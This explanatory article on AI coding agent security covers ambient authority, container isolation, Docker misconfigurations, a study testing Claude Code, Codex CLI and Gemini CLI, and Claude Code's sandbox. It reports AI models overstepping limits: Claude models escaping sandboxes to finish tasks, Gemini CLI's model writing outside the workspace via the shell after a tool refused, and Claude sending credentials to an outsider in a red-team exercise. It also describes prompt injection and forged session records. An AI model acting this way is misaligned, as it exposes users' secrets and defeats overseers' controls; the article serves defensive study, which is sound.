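# Security of AI agent containers and host permissions

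## What a program can reach, and what a container changes

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. Its tools run commands, open and change files, fetch web pages and log in to online services. An ordinary program called the agent runtime builds the prompts, carries out the tool calls and checks permissions. All of this happens on a computer called the host, such as a developer's laptop or a rented server. The harm an agent can do there depends largely on which files, passwords and network connections its commands can reach.

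Two older mechanisms, the user account and the container, usually determine what a program can reach. A container gives a group of programs a restricted view of the machine. Both mechanisms suit software that the computer's owner has already chosen to trust. They fit agents badly because an agent's next action depends on text it has just read, and strangers may have written some of that text.

### What an account gives to a program

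The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls files, memory, devices and the network. To open a file, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, with the file's name and the kind of access it needs. On Linux and similar systems, the kernel checks the program's user account against the owner and permission settings stored with the file, then grants or refuses the request. A program normally runs under the same account as whatever started it. When someone logs in and opens a text editor, the editor runs under that person's account, and so does anything the editor starts.

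That check does not depend on which program sent the request, or why. For example, the private key a developer uses to log in to remote servers usually sits in a hidden folder called .ssh, with settings that let only its owner read it. Those settings keep out other people who have accounts on the machine but not the owner's own programs, so a game, a spreadsheet and a coding agent can all open the key. The same is true of saved mail, browser sessions, cloud passwords and tax returns. Apple's macOS asks the user before an application first opens certain folders, such as Documents, but a command-line program generally shares whatever permission its terminal window already has.

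Coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The guidance draws on the work of the company's AI red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Its examples of what an attacker would want from a developer's machine are the contents of the .ssh folder, private source code, and .env files, which are small text files where projects keep their passwords and access tokens.

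The general name for this arrangement is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises but does not select. The paper's example is file permissions on Unix, the ancestor of Linux. A program that opens a file presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which user the program runs as. The program therefore cannot limit a request to the part of its authority that the task needs.

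Miller and colleagues give a practical reason why systems assign permissions to something as coarse as a person's account. If each file carries a list of who may use it, the names on that list must stay fairly stable for administrators to keep it up to date. People's accounts are stable, while running programs come and go by the second. They knew of no system built on such lists that treated each running program as a separate party with its own permissions.

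### The confused deputy

A characteristic problem with ambient authority arises when one program acts for more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a story that is true apart from some changed details. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a runnable form) in a system folder. The operators gave the compiler permission to write in that folder so that it could record statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same folder, and one day a user named the billing file as the place for the output. Because the compiler had permission to write in the folder, the operating system let it proceed, and the billing information was lost.

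Hardy then considers the obvious repairs and finds that none of them works. The compiler can't refuse to write into other folders, since users have good reasons to send output there. It can't carry a list of sensitive files either, because somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare's engineers added a system call for switching between the two, but some of their applications soon needed more than two.

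His preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no such reference to pass along, so the trick would not work. Mainstream operating systems kept using accounts and permission lists.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from a security software company, argues that an agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense. The agent holds the user's authority, and it acts on words from the user, web pages, files and other programs. In one respect it is worse off than Hardy's compiler. The compiler received file names through a separate, well-defined slot, while a language model has to work out from the text itself whose wish a sentence expresses. Capabilities would narrow the problem but not remove it, because an agent that legitimately holds references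 to both a secret file and a network connection can still send the secret out.

### Tests for a boundary

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence had been a barrier around the whole system and all its users. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, considered the harder case of a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can write programs. The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every use of data, programs or devices against a list of what the user may do. An implementation must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

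Anderson applied the tests to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time. Its hardware resembled a reference monitor because it confined each user's program to that program's own memory. But the operating system switched this check off while working on a program's behalf, so the hardware failed the second test. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to pass the third test.

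Anderson's criteria still help separate real barriers from advice. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study that compares coding agents with operating systems, finds that rules written in the prompt meet none of them. Suppose a user's standing instructions tell an agent never to open the .ssh folder. Later text can lead the model to ignore the rule, a command can open the folder without anything checking the rule, and nobody can verify in advance how a model will respond to every possible input.

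A boundary also needs a policy to enforce. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, three of which recur throughout agent security. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Fail-safe defaults mean that a program has no access until someone grants it, so a forgotten case ends in a refusal. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, much like Anderson's second test. Their main claim for least privilege was modest, that it limits the damage from an accident or error. An agent that runs under a person's account falls well short of least privilege, since it may need twenty files to rename a variable but has access to all the person's files.

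Even with perfect access control, a program can leak data it is allowed to read. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives data to a service program and blocks its access to everything else. The program could still leak the data to its owner by writing it to a file the owner can read, encoding a few bits in the bill, or varying the load on the machine in a pattern that another program can observe. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent leaks through total isolation, but Lampson called this rule impractical. He also noted that a service that does its job badly leaves evidence in its output, while one that leaks data usually leaves none. An agent that must read a private project and contact the internet poses the same problem as Lampson's service program, but its internet connection can carry far more data than a bill.

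### How a Linux container works

A container is a group of ordinary processes (running programs) whose view of the system is restricted by the kernel. It does not run on a separate operating system. Four features of the Linux kernel provide most of this restriction, and software such as Docker switches them on together.

Namespaces control what the processes in a container can see. Each container gets its own process list, file tree and network connections, which Docker describes as the first and most straightforward form of isolation. Unless the operator arranges otherwise, programs in the container have no path to files in the user's home folder. Containers on the same host can still contact one another where the configuration permits traffic between them, and Docker compares them to physical machines connected to a common switch.

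Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container's processes can use, so that one container cannot exhaust the machine. According to Docker, they play no part in protecting one container's data from another.

Linux capabilities divide the powers of root, the all-powerful administrator account on Unix systems, into a short, fixed list of broad powers. Despite the name, they are not Hardy's capabilities. Miller and colleagues point out that a single one lets its holder change the owner of any file on the system. Docker starts a container with only some of these powers, so a program that is root inside the container is much weaker than root on the host. It may, for instance, be unable to load new code into the kernel. Docker can also use a user namespace, which maps root in the container to an unprivileged account on the host, but this is off by default.

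Seccomp filters system calls. Docker's default filter, which Docker describes as "moderately protective", disables around 44 of more than 300 calls. A stricter filter would break more software.

All four features are part of the host's own kernel, so any mistakes in them are too. O'Reilly's *Docker security* calls the shared kernel a single point of failure, because a flaw there could let a process break out of its container and take over the machine. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) examined a sandbox product built on ordinary containers and found that the kernel version visible inside the sandbox exactly matched the host's. They conclude that every published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger applies inside such a container until the host is patched.

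This is a poor boundary by Anderson's third test. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and although much of that is drivers that a given machine never loads, nobody could analyse and test the rest completely. A container on a well-maintained host still stops many attacks, since an attacker needs a working kernel flaw or a careless setting to escape. Where that is not enough, operators can put a second kernel between the agent and the host, either by running the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, or by using a user-space kernel, a program that answers most of the container's system calls itself.

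### Settings that reopen the container

A careless setting needs no kernel flaw at all. Several common options exist precisely to give a container part of the host back.

The most common way to give a container access to the host is the bind mount, which makes a host folder or file visible inside the container. An agent can hardly work on a project without one. By default, programs in the container can also write to the mounted folder, and Docker notes that they may create, change or delete important system files if those are mounted. A mount can also be made read-only. The agent's access depends on how much the operator mounts. Mounting one project folder exposes only that folder, while mounting the home folder exposes nearly everything the account could reach without a container. On Docker Desktop, the company's product for personal computers, containers can reach only the host files that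 the user has shared or mounted, and the program that serves those files runs as the Docker Desktop user. Docker points out that a container's root therefore cannot open an administrator's files. This does not protect the user's own keys if they are in a shared or mounted folder, because the user can read them.

Any program that can send commands through a mounted Docker socket effectively has root's power over the host. The socket is the local connection to the Docker service, the background program that creates containers. That service normally runs as root on the host, and on request it will attach any host folder to a new container, including the top-level folder that holds all the others, without limiting what the container may do there. Docker therefore says that only trusted users should control the service. Marking the socket read-only inside the container does not help, because that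 protects the socket file but does not restrict the commands sent through it.

Docker's service originally listened on a network address local to the machine, which left it open to forged requests sent through a web browser. Version 0.5.2 moved it to a Unix socket, a special file to which ordinary file permissions apply. Those permissions are based on accounts, so if a developer's account can command Docker, every program the developer runs can too.

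Privileged mode removes most of a container's restrictions at once. On a Linux host, a privileged container has all of root's powers, runs without the seccomp filter and can use the machine's devices. Developers use this mode when software in a container needs hardware access or has to start its own containers. Docker Desktop runs containers inside a virtual machine, so a privileged container gains power over that machine and the Docker service within it. Docker also offers a stricter option, Enhanced Container Isolation, which keeps even privileged containers within their own boundary.

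With host networking, which people choose for speed or convenience, a container uses the host's network instead of its own. Many programs on a developer's machine, such as test databases and local dashboards, don't ask for a password because they accept connections only from the machine itself. A container with host networking can connect to them too.

Secrets in environment variables can leak even when nobody has weakened the container's isolation. An environment variable is a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts and normally passes to every program it starts. Operators often deliver passwords and access tokens to containers this way. Every command the agent runs can then read them, and because a token works from anywhere, the container does not limit its use. NVIDIA's red team recommends a design in which the agent never receives the secret and another component adds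 it to the requests that need it.

### From packaging to code written on the spot

The idea behind the container is older than Linux. In 1979 Unix gained chroot, a command that makes a program treat one folder as the top of the file tree. It hid files but little else. OpenVZ, which appeared in 2005, split one Linux machine into several that looked independent, and the designers of namespaces set out to rebuild its features in a form the main Linux kernel could accept. Work on control groups began in 2006, and according to Docker, the kernel's namespaces were in place by July 2008. Docker was released in 2013 and made containers popular by letting developers bundle a program with everything it needed and run the bundle unchanged on another machine.

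Containers appealed mostly because of this kind of convenience. O'Reilly's account lists two benefits, simpler software distribution and more sharing of a computer's resources. A container typically ran a web server or database that an operator had selected, configured and expected to behave the same way every day. Hosting companies also used containers to separate customers who had no reason to trust one another, and that business contributed much to the development of control groups. Even in hosting, somebody had chosen each program and could inspect it before it ran.

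With an agent, no one has read the code beforehand, because the code does not exist until the model writes it. A coding agent writes a script, runs it, looks at the result and writes another. NVIDIA's red team treats this as running arbitrary code by design, and draws a practical conclusion about where to put the controls. A check in the agent runtime can inspect a command before it starts. Once the command has started a program of its own, the runtime cannot see or control what that program does. Limits that the operating system enforces cover every process in the sandbox, however it began. (A sandbox is any enforced boundary around what an agent's code can reach.)

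An outsider may also write the text that steers the code. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. It can appear in a web page, a code repository, a proposed change to a project, or a reply from an MCP server, a program that offers agents tools or data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to Li and colleagues, agents are vulnerable because one model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents without being able to distinguish them, and because whatever it produces runs with the user's full authority. They observe that operating systems developed on the assumption that a running program may be hostile, whereas agent designers have treated the model as a cooperative component.

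Developers already run strangers' code when they install packages from public collections, often several times a week, and each package can read everything the account can read. This is a good reason to think that accounts gave programs too much access even before agents came along. Agents increase the exposure because they can act on instructions in the text they read. A malicious paragraph in a project's documentation can do harm when an agent opens the file, without anyone being tricked into installing a package. Checking the software does not remove this risk, because a connector that has passed every audit will still deliver a poisoned document.

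Attackers are only part of the danger. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from the company that makes the Claude models, sorts the risks by where the harm begins:

- User misuse covers malice and carelessness alike, from a deliberate request for harm to a destructive command that the user doesn't understand.
- Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox in order to finish a task. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, the company says, but are also better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down.
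- External attackers work through tools, files or the network. Their methods include prompt injection and also conventional attacks on the software around the model.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee and persuaded them to start the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with a prompt the researcher had written. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions but included a request to send the employee's stored cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was playing an outsider, but the instruction came from the legitimate user. Anthropic's defences in the model look for departures from what the user wants, and there were none to detect here. The company concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped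 the theft: a block on the outgoing connection and a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach.

Training reduces the risk. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers got past Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since superseded, in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, they succeeded in about 5 to 6% of cases. The first figure is impressive, but the second is too high to protect something like a bank account, especially since attackers can often retry for free. Approval prompts, which ask a person to confirm each action, also have weaknesses. Limits on the environment work the same way whoever causes the problem. If a credential never enters the sandbox, neither a careless user, a misbehaving model nor a thief can extract it from there.

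### One task in three settings

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The job needs the project's source code, the test runner and perhaps a few downloaded libraries. The developer uses a Linux laptop with an ordinary account that has no permission to use Docker, and has added no other sandbox. The containers in this example use Docker's default settings except for their mounts.

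| What the agent's commands can reach | Run from the home folder | Container with only the project mounted | Container with the home folder and Docker socket mounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project source, its history, any .env file in it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SSH keys and cloud credentials in the home folder | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mail, browser sessions and documents in the home folder | Yes | No | Yes |
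| Secrets in the terminal's environment variables | Yes | Only if someone passes them in | Yes, with the Docker service's help |
| Host files that only root or another user may read | No | No | Yes, through the Docker service |
| Other containers' files | No | No | Yes, through the Docker service |
| The internet | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first setting, the agent can read everything the developer can and change most of it. Starting it in the project folder don't limit this access, because the kernel doesn't restrict a program based on the folder it starts in. In Anthropic's exercise, the employee's credentials were in a home folder exposed in this way. Many Linux users also let their own account control Docker so they don't have to type an administrator's password. An agent running under such an account has the wider access shown in the right-hand column, even if it isn't in a container.

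The setup in the middle column is a large improvement for very little work, but it leaves some gaps. The project may contain secrets, either in a .env file or in an old version kept in its history. Docker does not restrict outgoing connections by default, so an injected instruction could make the agent send the whole project to a stranger. To prevent that, the developer needs an egress allowlist, a list of the only network addresses that code in the sandbox may contact. Changes the agent makes to the mounted project also appear on the host. If the agent alters a script and the developer later runs it in an ordinary terminal, the script runs with the developer's full permissions. For this reason, NVIDIA's red team worries most about configuration files, some of which contain commands that the developer's tools run automatically outside any sandbox. It wants the agent blocked from every such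 file, even inside the project.

The container in the right-hand column protects less than no container would. Mounting the home folder restores the agent's access to the developer's keys and mail. Mounting the Docker socket also gives the agent control over the entire host, which the developer's account never had, because the Docker service acts as root for any program that can send it commands. Developers can end up with this setup for ordinary reasons. The tests may need a temporary database that the project starts through Docker, so the developer mounts the socket. The agent may need the developer's key to download a private library, and mounting the home folder is the quickest way to supply it.

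## Three coding agents that run as the user: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI

Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI (command-line interface) from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are coding agents that a developer starts from a terminal. Each runs under the developer's own account and has all of that account's access unless something limits it. In October 2026, Li and colleagues used these three products to test their claim that coding agents now do much of an operating system's work but have almost none of the protections that operating systems have gained over fifty years.

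### An operating system with one privilege level

Li and colleagues call an agent an operating system if it meets three criteria. First, it shares the host's files, processes and network connections among several activities, such as the main task, background jobs and sub-agents (agents that the main one starts to handle part of the work). Second, those activities reach the host through an interface the agent controls, the tool call. Third, the agent keeps notes, settings and schedules that outlast one session and shape the next. A chatbot meets none of these criteria, but the three coding agents meet all of them, as do OpenHands and AutoGPT, two open agent platforms they also checked.

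The "ring 0" in the study's title is one of the numbered privilege levels, called rings, that processors enforce. On an ordinary PC, the kernel runs in ring 0, where it can do anything the hardware allows, and other programs run in ring 3, with far fewer privileges. An agent has no equivalent of ring 3, so it can act on a fetched web page or a downloaded skill (a package of instructions that adds an ability) with the same authority as on the developer's own request.

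This is an analogy. An agent's commands run in ring 3 like any other user's, and the kernel still keeps them out of other users' private files. The agent itself lacks a second privilege level to separate the user's instructions from text written by strangers. The analogy is also loose because a real kernel handles every request a program makes, while an agent handles only the launch of a shell command, which then makes its requests directly to the host's kernel.

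### 116 mechanisms, 65 of them missing

To find out which protections agents lack, the authors took their checklist from standard operating-system textbooks, because papers about agents would have covered only the gaps that someone had already noticed. The checklist has 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, including files, networking, identity and time. For each mechanism, they looked for a counterpart in product documentation, source code and published research, and assigned one of five verdicts.

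| Verdict | Meaning | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 | Reading a file |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 | A path check in one tool |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | Present, but behaves differently | 14 | An activity log that the agent itself writes |
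| Novel | A problem that operating systems never had | 9 | Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for |

The counts add up to more than 116 because the nine novel mechanisms also carry one of the other labels. Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system looks protected. Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact, only four are protections, and all four sit at the border between the agent and the host. They include sandboxes and hooks (the developer's own code that runs before or after a tool call).

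One missing protection is the ability to undo a half-finished job. A database can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent's changes aren't grouped this way, so if it renames a database column and then stops before updating the code that uses it, nothing restores the earlier state. Claude Code has checkpoints that rewind its file edits, but according to its documentation they don't restore changes made through shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the baseline and matched its success rate. A file system can't undo effects that have already left the machine, such as a sent email, and the mapping lists rollback for these effects as an unsolved problem.

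Skills don't declare which tools, folders or network addresses they need, so the agent runtime has nothing to enforce. A phone app, by contrast, must request access to the camera or the contact list, and the phone can deny it. Installing a skill amounts to running it, because its content consists of instructions.

Li and colleagues also find all six mechanisms for resource accounting missing, including any budget for tokens, so an agent stuck in a loop can keep spending its owner's money. They go too far in writing that no limit applies to the depth of sub-agents, meaning how many generations of them can start one another. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes such a limit. By default a sub-agent in Codex can't start further sub-agents, and at most six agent threads can be open at once.

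The total of 65 is therefore rough. It gives a missing crash report the same weight as a missing privilege boundary, and it counts some absences twice, such as control groups, which appear under both isolation and resource accounting. The broad pattern, that functions carried over but protections mostly didn't, would hold even if the items were counted quite differently.

### Thirteen experiments

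Because documentation can't always show whether a boundary holds in a running program, the authors ran thirteen experiments covering 25 of the mechanisms, chosen mostly where the documents left doubt. Each run began in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a fixed script issued the tool calls in place of a model, to test whether the agent runtime blocks an action regardless of what a model would choose. In others, a real model decided, with five repeats of each test. They tried each product's default permission mode, a mode for accepting file edits, and a bypass mode that switches off the permission checks. They judged the outcome from the state of the container, after finding that one tool printed "deleted" for a command the agent runtime had refused.

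For 16 of the 25 mechanisms, the result matched the verdict reached on paper. Seven results made the description more precise. For instance, the initial assumption was that any text could change an agent's idea of the date. A false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs because the agents checked the system clock, but they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. Two verdicts changed from "missing" to "degraded" because the agents had weak versions of two protections: an identifier for each running task and a label showing which agent sent a message.

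| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the workspace, bypass mode | Succeeds | Succeeds | Refused |
| Shell command writes to the same place, bypass mode | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Built-in fetch tool contacts an internal server | Refused | No such tool | Refused |
| Shell command contacts the same server | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
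| Sub-agent writes outside the workspace | Only if its parent can | Only if its parent can | Only if its parent can |
| User stops a background task | Reports success, but the process keeps running | Stops it | Has no stop tool |
| Forged record in a saved session | Loads as a user message | Loads as a user message | Loads as a user message |

### A check on a tool and a check on a process

Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the workspace, the folder the user has given the agent to work in, even in bypass mode. But the agent also has a shell tool, and shell commands open files through the host's kernel, which doesn't enforce the workspace boundary. In all five runs with a real model and no attacker, the model used the shell to write a file outside the workspace as part of its task. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write.

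A check inside a tool covers only the requests that pass through that tool, while a check that the kernel enforces on the process also covers everything the process starts. The difference is large for coding agents because they start many programs. Slides from a UT Austin course show a single request to Codex, to fix the handling of empty queries and run the relevant checks, starting six child processes that a rule in the file tool does not cover, including a text search, two test runs and two code checkers.

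According to a University of Vermont guide for administrators, Claude Code's built-in file tools and the shell can also reach the same files but are governed at different layers, so a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Claude Code's optional sandbox confines shell commands but not the file tools, which is the reverse of the gap in Gemini CLI's check.

Codex fits poorly with Li and colleagues' summary that access checks sit in tools and not in the process. OpenAI states that Codex's sandbox applies to the commands it starts as well as to its built-in file operations, and that tools such as package managers inherit the same limits, which makes it a check on the process. Li and colleagues found that Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both held in the two stricter modes, and that writes through the shell went unchecked in bypass mode. Their summary therefore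 describes what is left once a developer has switched the main protections off, which developers do mostly so that an agent can work unattended. The finding that Gemini CLI's remaining check stops so little is useful for those cases, but it doesn't follow that Codex lacks a process-wide boundary by default.

An internal server is a machine that can be reached only from inside a private network, such as a company's test database. A fetch tool that blocks internal addresses gives little protection if the shell can still contact them. With a real model, Codex contacted the internal server in all five runs, Gemini CLI did so in one, and Claude Code made no attempt. All three used the same model, so the differences probably come from each product's tools and instructions, although the authors did not separate these factors. According to OpenAI, Codex's sandbox turns off network access by default,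 so the Codex result should apply only where the user has loosened or disabled that setting.

Under all three products, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including any access keys stored there. When the researchers asked a real model to read such a secret, it printed the value in nine of 15 runs. Under Gemini CLI, the model masked the secret every time, but the masking came from the model and would not stop a program from reading the value.

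In some products, a second model reviews risky actions and approves or blocks them. Li and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex with broken replies, dropped connections and silence, and the action was blocked in all ten combinations. The reviewers also approved nearly all the harmless actions they reviewed. Their weakness is that they judge text the agent controls, and Codex stores the reviewer's verdict in a file the agent can write to. Li and colleagues didn't try to fool either reviewer, so it's unclear how easily someone could.

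### What sub-agents and resumed sessions inherit

In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. An agent therefore gained no extra write access by starting a sub-agent, but this still falls short of least privilege. For example, a developer might allow the main agent to write across the home folder, and the main agent might then send a sub-agent to read a library's documentation on the web. The sub-agent needs no write access, yet it is the one reading strangers' text. Server software has long handled this risk by passing risky input to a separate process with very few rights.

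Product documentation shows that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions by default, but developers can narrow them. OpenAI says a developer can mark a particular Codex sub-agent as read-only, though changes made during the parent session, such as turning off the sandbox, override the defaults in that sub-agent's file. Claude Code's built-in sub-agents inherit the conversation's permission rules, but Anthropic gives most of them a restricted set of tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that sub-agents in the open-source agent OpenCode inherit their parent's prohibitions but not its permissions.

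When a sub-agent finishes, the main agent receives its report with a label naming the sender. The label is text in the same input as the report, so a report can contain a false label. Claude Code rewrites false labels inside a report, and Gemini CLI encloses the report so that a false label can't pass as real. Under Codex, a false label looks identical to a real one. The experiment tested only the labels, not whether a false one changes what the main agent does.

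Saved sessions are a more serious problem. Each product keeps a transcript of the conversation as an ordinary file in the user's account so that the user can close the terminal and resume later. On resuming, all three loaded a forged record as though the user had typed it, in 24 of 24 runs. They ignored records in the wrong format in all 18 control runs, so they check a record's format but not its origin. Anyone who can edit the file once can therefore place instructions in a later session, and these carry more weight with the model than text on a web page because they appear to come from the user.

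Li and colleagues don't classify this as an exploit, since it requires write access to the user's files. That is fair by the usual standards of software security, which treat an attacker with such access as having already compromised the user. It is less reassuring for an agent, which has that access too. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex could both rewrite their own transcripts. Li and colleagues notified the vendors and propose two repairs: a resume step that verifies what it loads, and a log of every tool call that the agent can add to but not change. The log matters because people would also rely on the transcript to investigate an incident. Resuming a session doesn't restore its permission mode, which is the right behavior, because otherwise a session that once ran without checks could silently return to that state.

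Text that an agent saves in a memory file loads into its next session as instructions, and text in the user-level memory file loads in every project. Deleting the file doesn't fully remove the text, because a copy stays in the transcript.

### How far the results reach

The experiments test whether a boundary exists, not how often an attack gets through. For example, most of the tools had no check to stop an agent from overwriting a change that another program made after the agent read the file. Yet in all 99 valid runs with a real model, the change survived because the model reread the file or added to it without replacing it. The missing check is still a reason to expect trouble from a careless or manipulated model.

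The study doesn't measure how well a model's training resists injected instructions, because it treats the model as the processor on which the operating system runs. The real-model runs used one model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, for all three products. Most Claude Code users don't run it with an OpenAI model, so the scripted results carry over to ordinary use better than the real-model ones. No one was present to answer prompts during the runs. By the study's calculation, five successes in five attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as 57 percent, and the study claims only that no exception occurred.

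For 84 of the 116 mechanisms, the researchers reached their verdict without an experiment, by analyzing documentation and design, and they describe these verdicts as arguments about where enforcement takes place. They estimate that if those verdicts changed as often as the tested ones did, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. But the 25 tested mechanisms were not a random sample, so the estimate could be off in either direction. A verdict based on documentation can also miss something in the documentation, as happened with Codex's limit on nested sub-agents. Pirch and colleagues independently arrived at the operating-system comparison while testing a different class of assistants, which suggests that the comparison isn't peculiar to one team's checklist.

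### A sandbox around the whole agent

Li and colleagues argue that current defences concentrate on the agent's boundary. Most either confine the agent as a whole or vet the skills and servers connected to it. According to Li and colleagues, a sandbox around the agent does not change any assessment of its internal security. Sub-agents still share one set of permissions, the transcript can still be edited, and web pages still reach the same model as the user's request. This description is correct, but whether these weaknesses matter depends on what the sandbox contains.

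The experiments are a good argument for the outer boundary. Every run took place in a disposable container, and a relay outside it held the key for the model service. When Gemini CLI's model wrote a file it should not have written, the damage was confined to the container. The same agent making that write in a developer's home folder could have overwritten any file the developer owns.

The same approach reduces several of the other weaknesses. An egress allowlist outside the container can stop a shell command from contacting an internal server, and control groups can cap the agent's memory, though not its spending on tokens. Anthropic also advises users who want the file tools, MCP servers and hooks inside one boundary to run the Claude Code process itself in a container or virtual machine. OpenAI says its own deployment of Codex follows the principle of productive work inside a bounded environment.

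In the paper's audit, a host sandbox is one of the few defences that meet all three of Anderson's tests, while a hook that intercepts tool calls gets only partial credit for verifiability. The sandbox's grade is generous, because the audit requires only that someone can check the policy in advance, and an ordinary container is too large to pass Anderson's test. Still, a rule enforced by the kernel, unlike a line in a prompt, holds "even when the agent is wrong" about what it is doing, as the UT Austin course puts it.

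A sandbox does not help when the agent's job puts valuable data and strangers' text in the same place. Take an agent that sorts a person's email and can send replies. If a message contains planted instructions to forward last month's invoices, the agent can comply without leaving its sandbox, because it is allowed to read and send mail. A rule inside the agent would stop this, such as the one Li and colleagues propose, that tool results and file contents cannot authorise an action by themselves. The lack of internal barriers matters much less for a coding agent with one project mounted and no credentials, because its sandbox holds little besides source code.

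Developers can partly separate an agent's web access from its secrets by running more than one sandbox. The sub-agent that reads web pages gets its own container without keys or private files, and sends a report to the main agent. An injected instruction can't be used to steal secrets from that container, but the report can still carry the instruction to the main agent, which has all of its own permissions when it reads the report.

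## Claude Code: approval prompts and an operating-system sandbox

Claude Code launched without a sandbox. Its commands ran with the developer's full access, and its main protection was a prompt asking the developer to approve each risky step. Anthropic later added a sandbox for shell commands, which the operating system enforces. Anthropic staff and outside researchers have since found gaps in both the prompts and the sandbox.

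### Approval prompts

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers, who can read a shell command and judge what it will do.

Users tired of the prompts within weeks. They approved roughly 93% of them, and Anthropic found that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. But a dangerous request can look much like the dozens of harmless ones before it, and a user in the habit of approving those may approve it too.

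Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They had largely stopped checking single steps and instead watched for the work to go off course. Anthropic doubts this habit will stay effective, because better models write longer and more ambitious commands, and a person running several agents can't follow them all.

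Developers can instead use Claude Code's auto mode, which leaves approvals to a reviewing model. The model misses about 17% of the cases where Claude goes beyond what the user wanted.

### What Seatbelt and bubblewrap enforce

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, regardless of who approved it. Claude Code can therefore ask for approval less often, and Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

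On macOS, Claude Code runs each command under Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the operating system. The kernel checks the command's requests against a list of rules that Claude Code supplies. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, an open-source program that gives the command its own view of the system through the same kernel namespaces that containers use. The command can see the host's files, but the kernel refuses writes to any folder that bubblewrap has not made writable. By default, a command can write to the workspace, a temporary folder and any other folders the developer has added.

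These limits also apply to every process the command starts, so a script that Claude wrote can't get around them by opening files itself, the way shell commands got around the check in Gemini CLI's file tool. But the sandboxed command still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw is as dangerous here as in an ordinary container.

A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no direct outside connection, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks each requested hostname against an egress allowlist, which starts empty. In the ordinary permission mode, Claude Code prompts the developer the first time a command needs a new host. Tools that can't use a proxy, including most database drivers, fail to connect.

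The proxy allows or blocks a connection based on its destination. It doesn't decrypt the traffic by default, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload of private files. Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can allow data exfiltration.

Several default settings make the sandbox easier to avoid than this description suggests:

- The sandbox is off until the developer turns it on, and it doesn't exist for Claude Code running directly on Windows.
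- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. A setting makes it exit instead.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside. In the ordinary mode the developer has to approve the retry, but a standing rule that allows the command also allows the retry, and in bypass mode nobody has to approve it.
- Docker commands don't work inside the sandbox, so developers who need them have to exempt them. An exempt command runs with the developer's full access.

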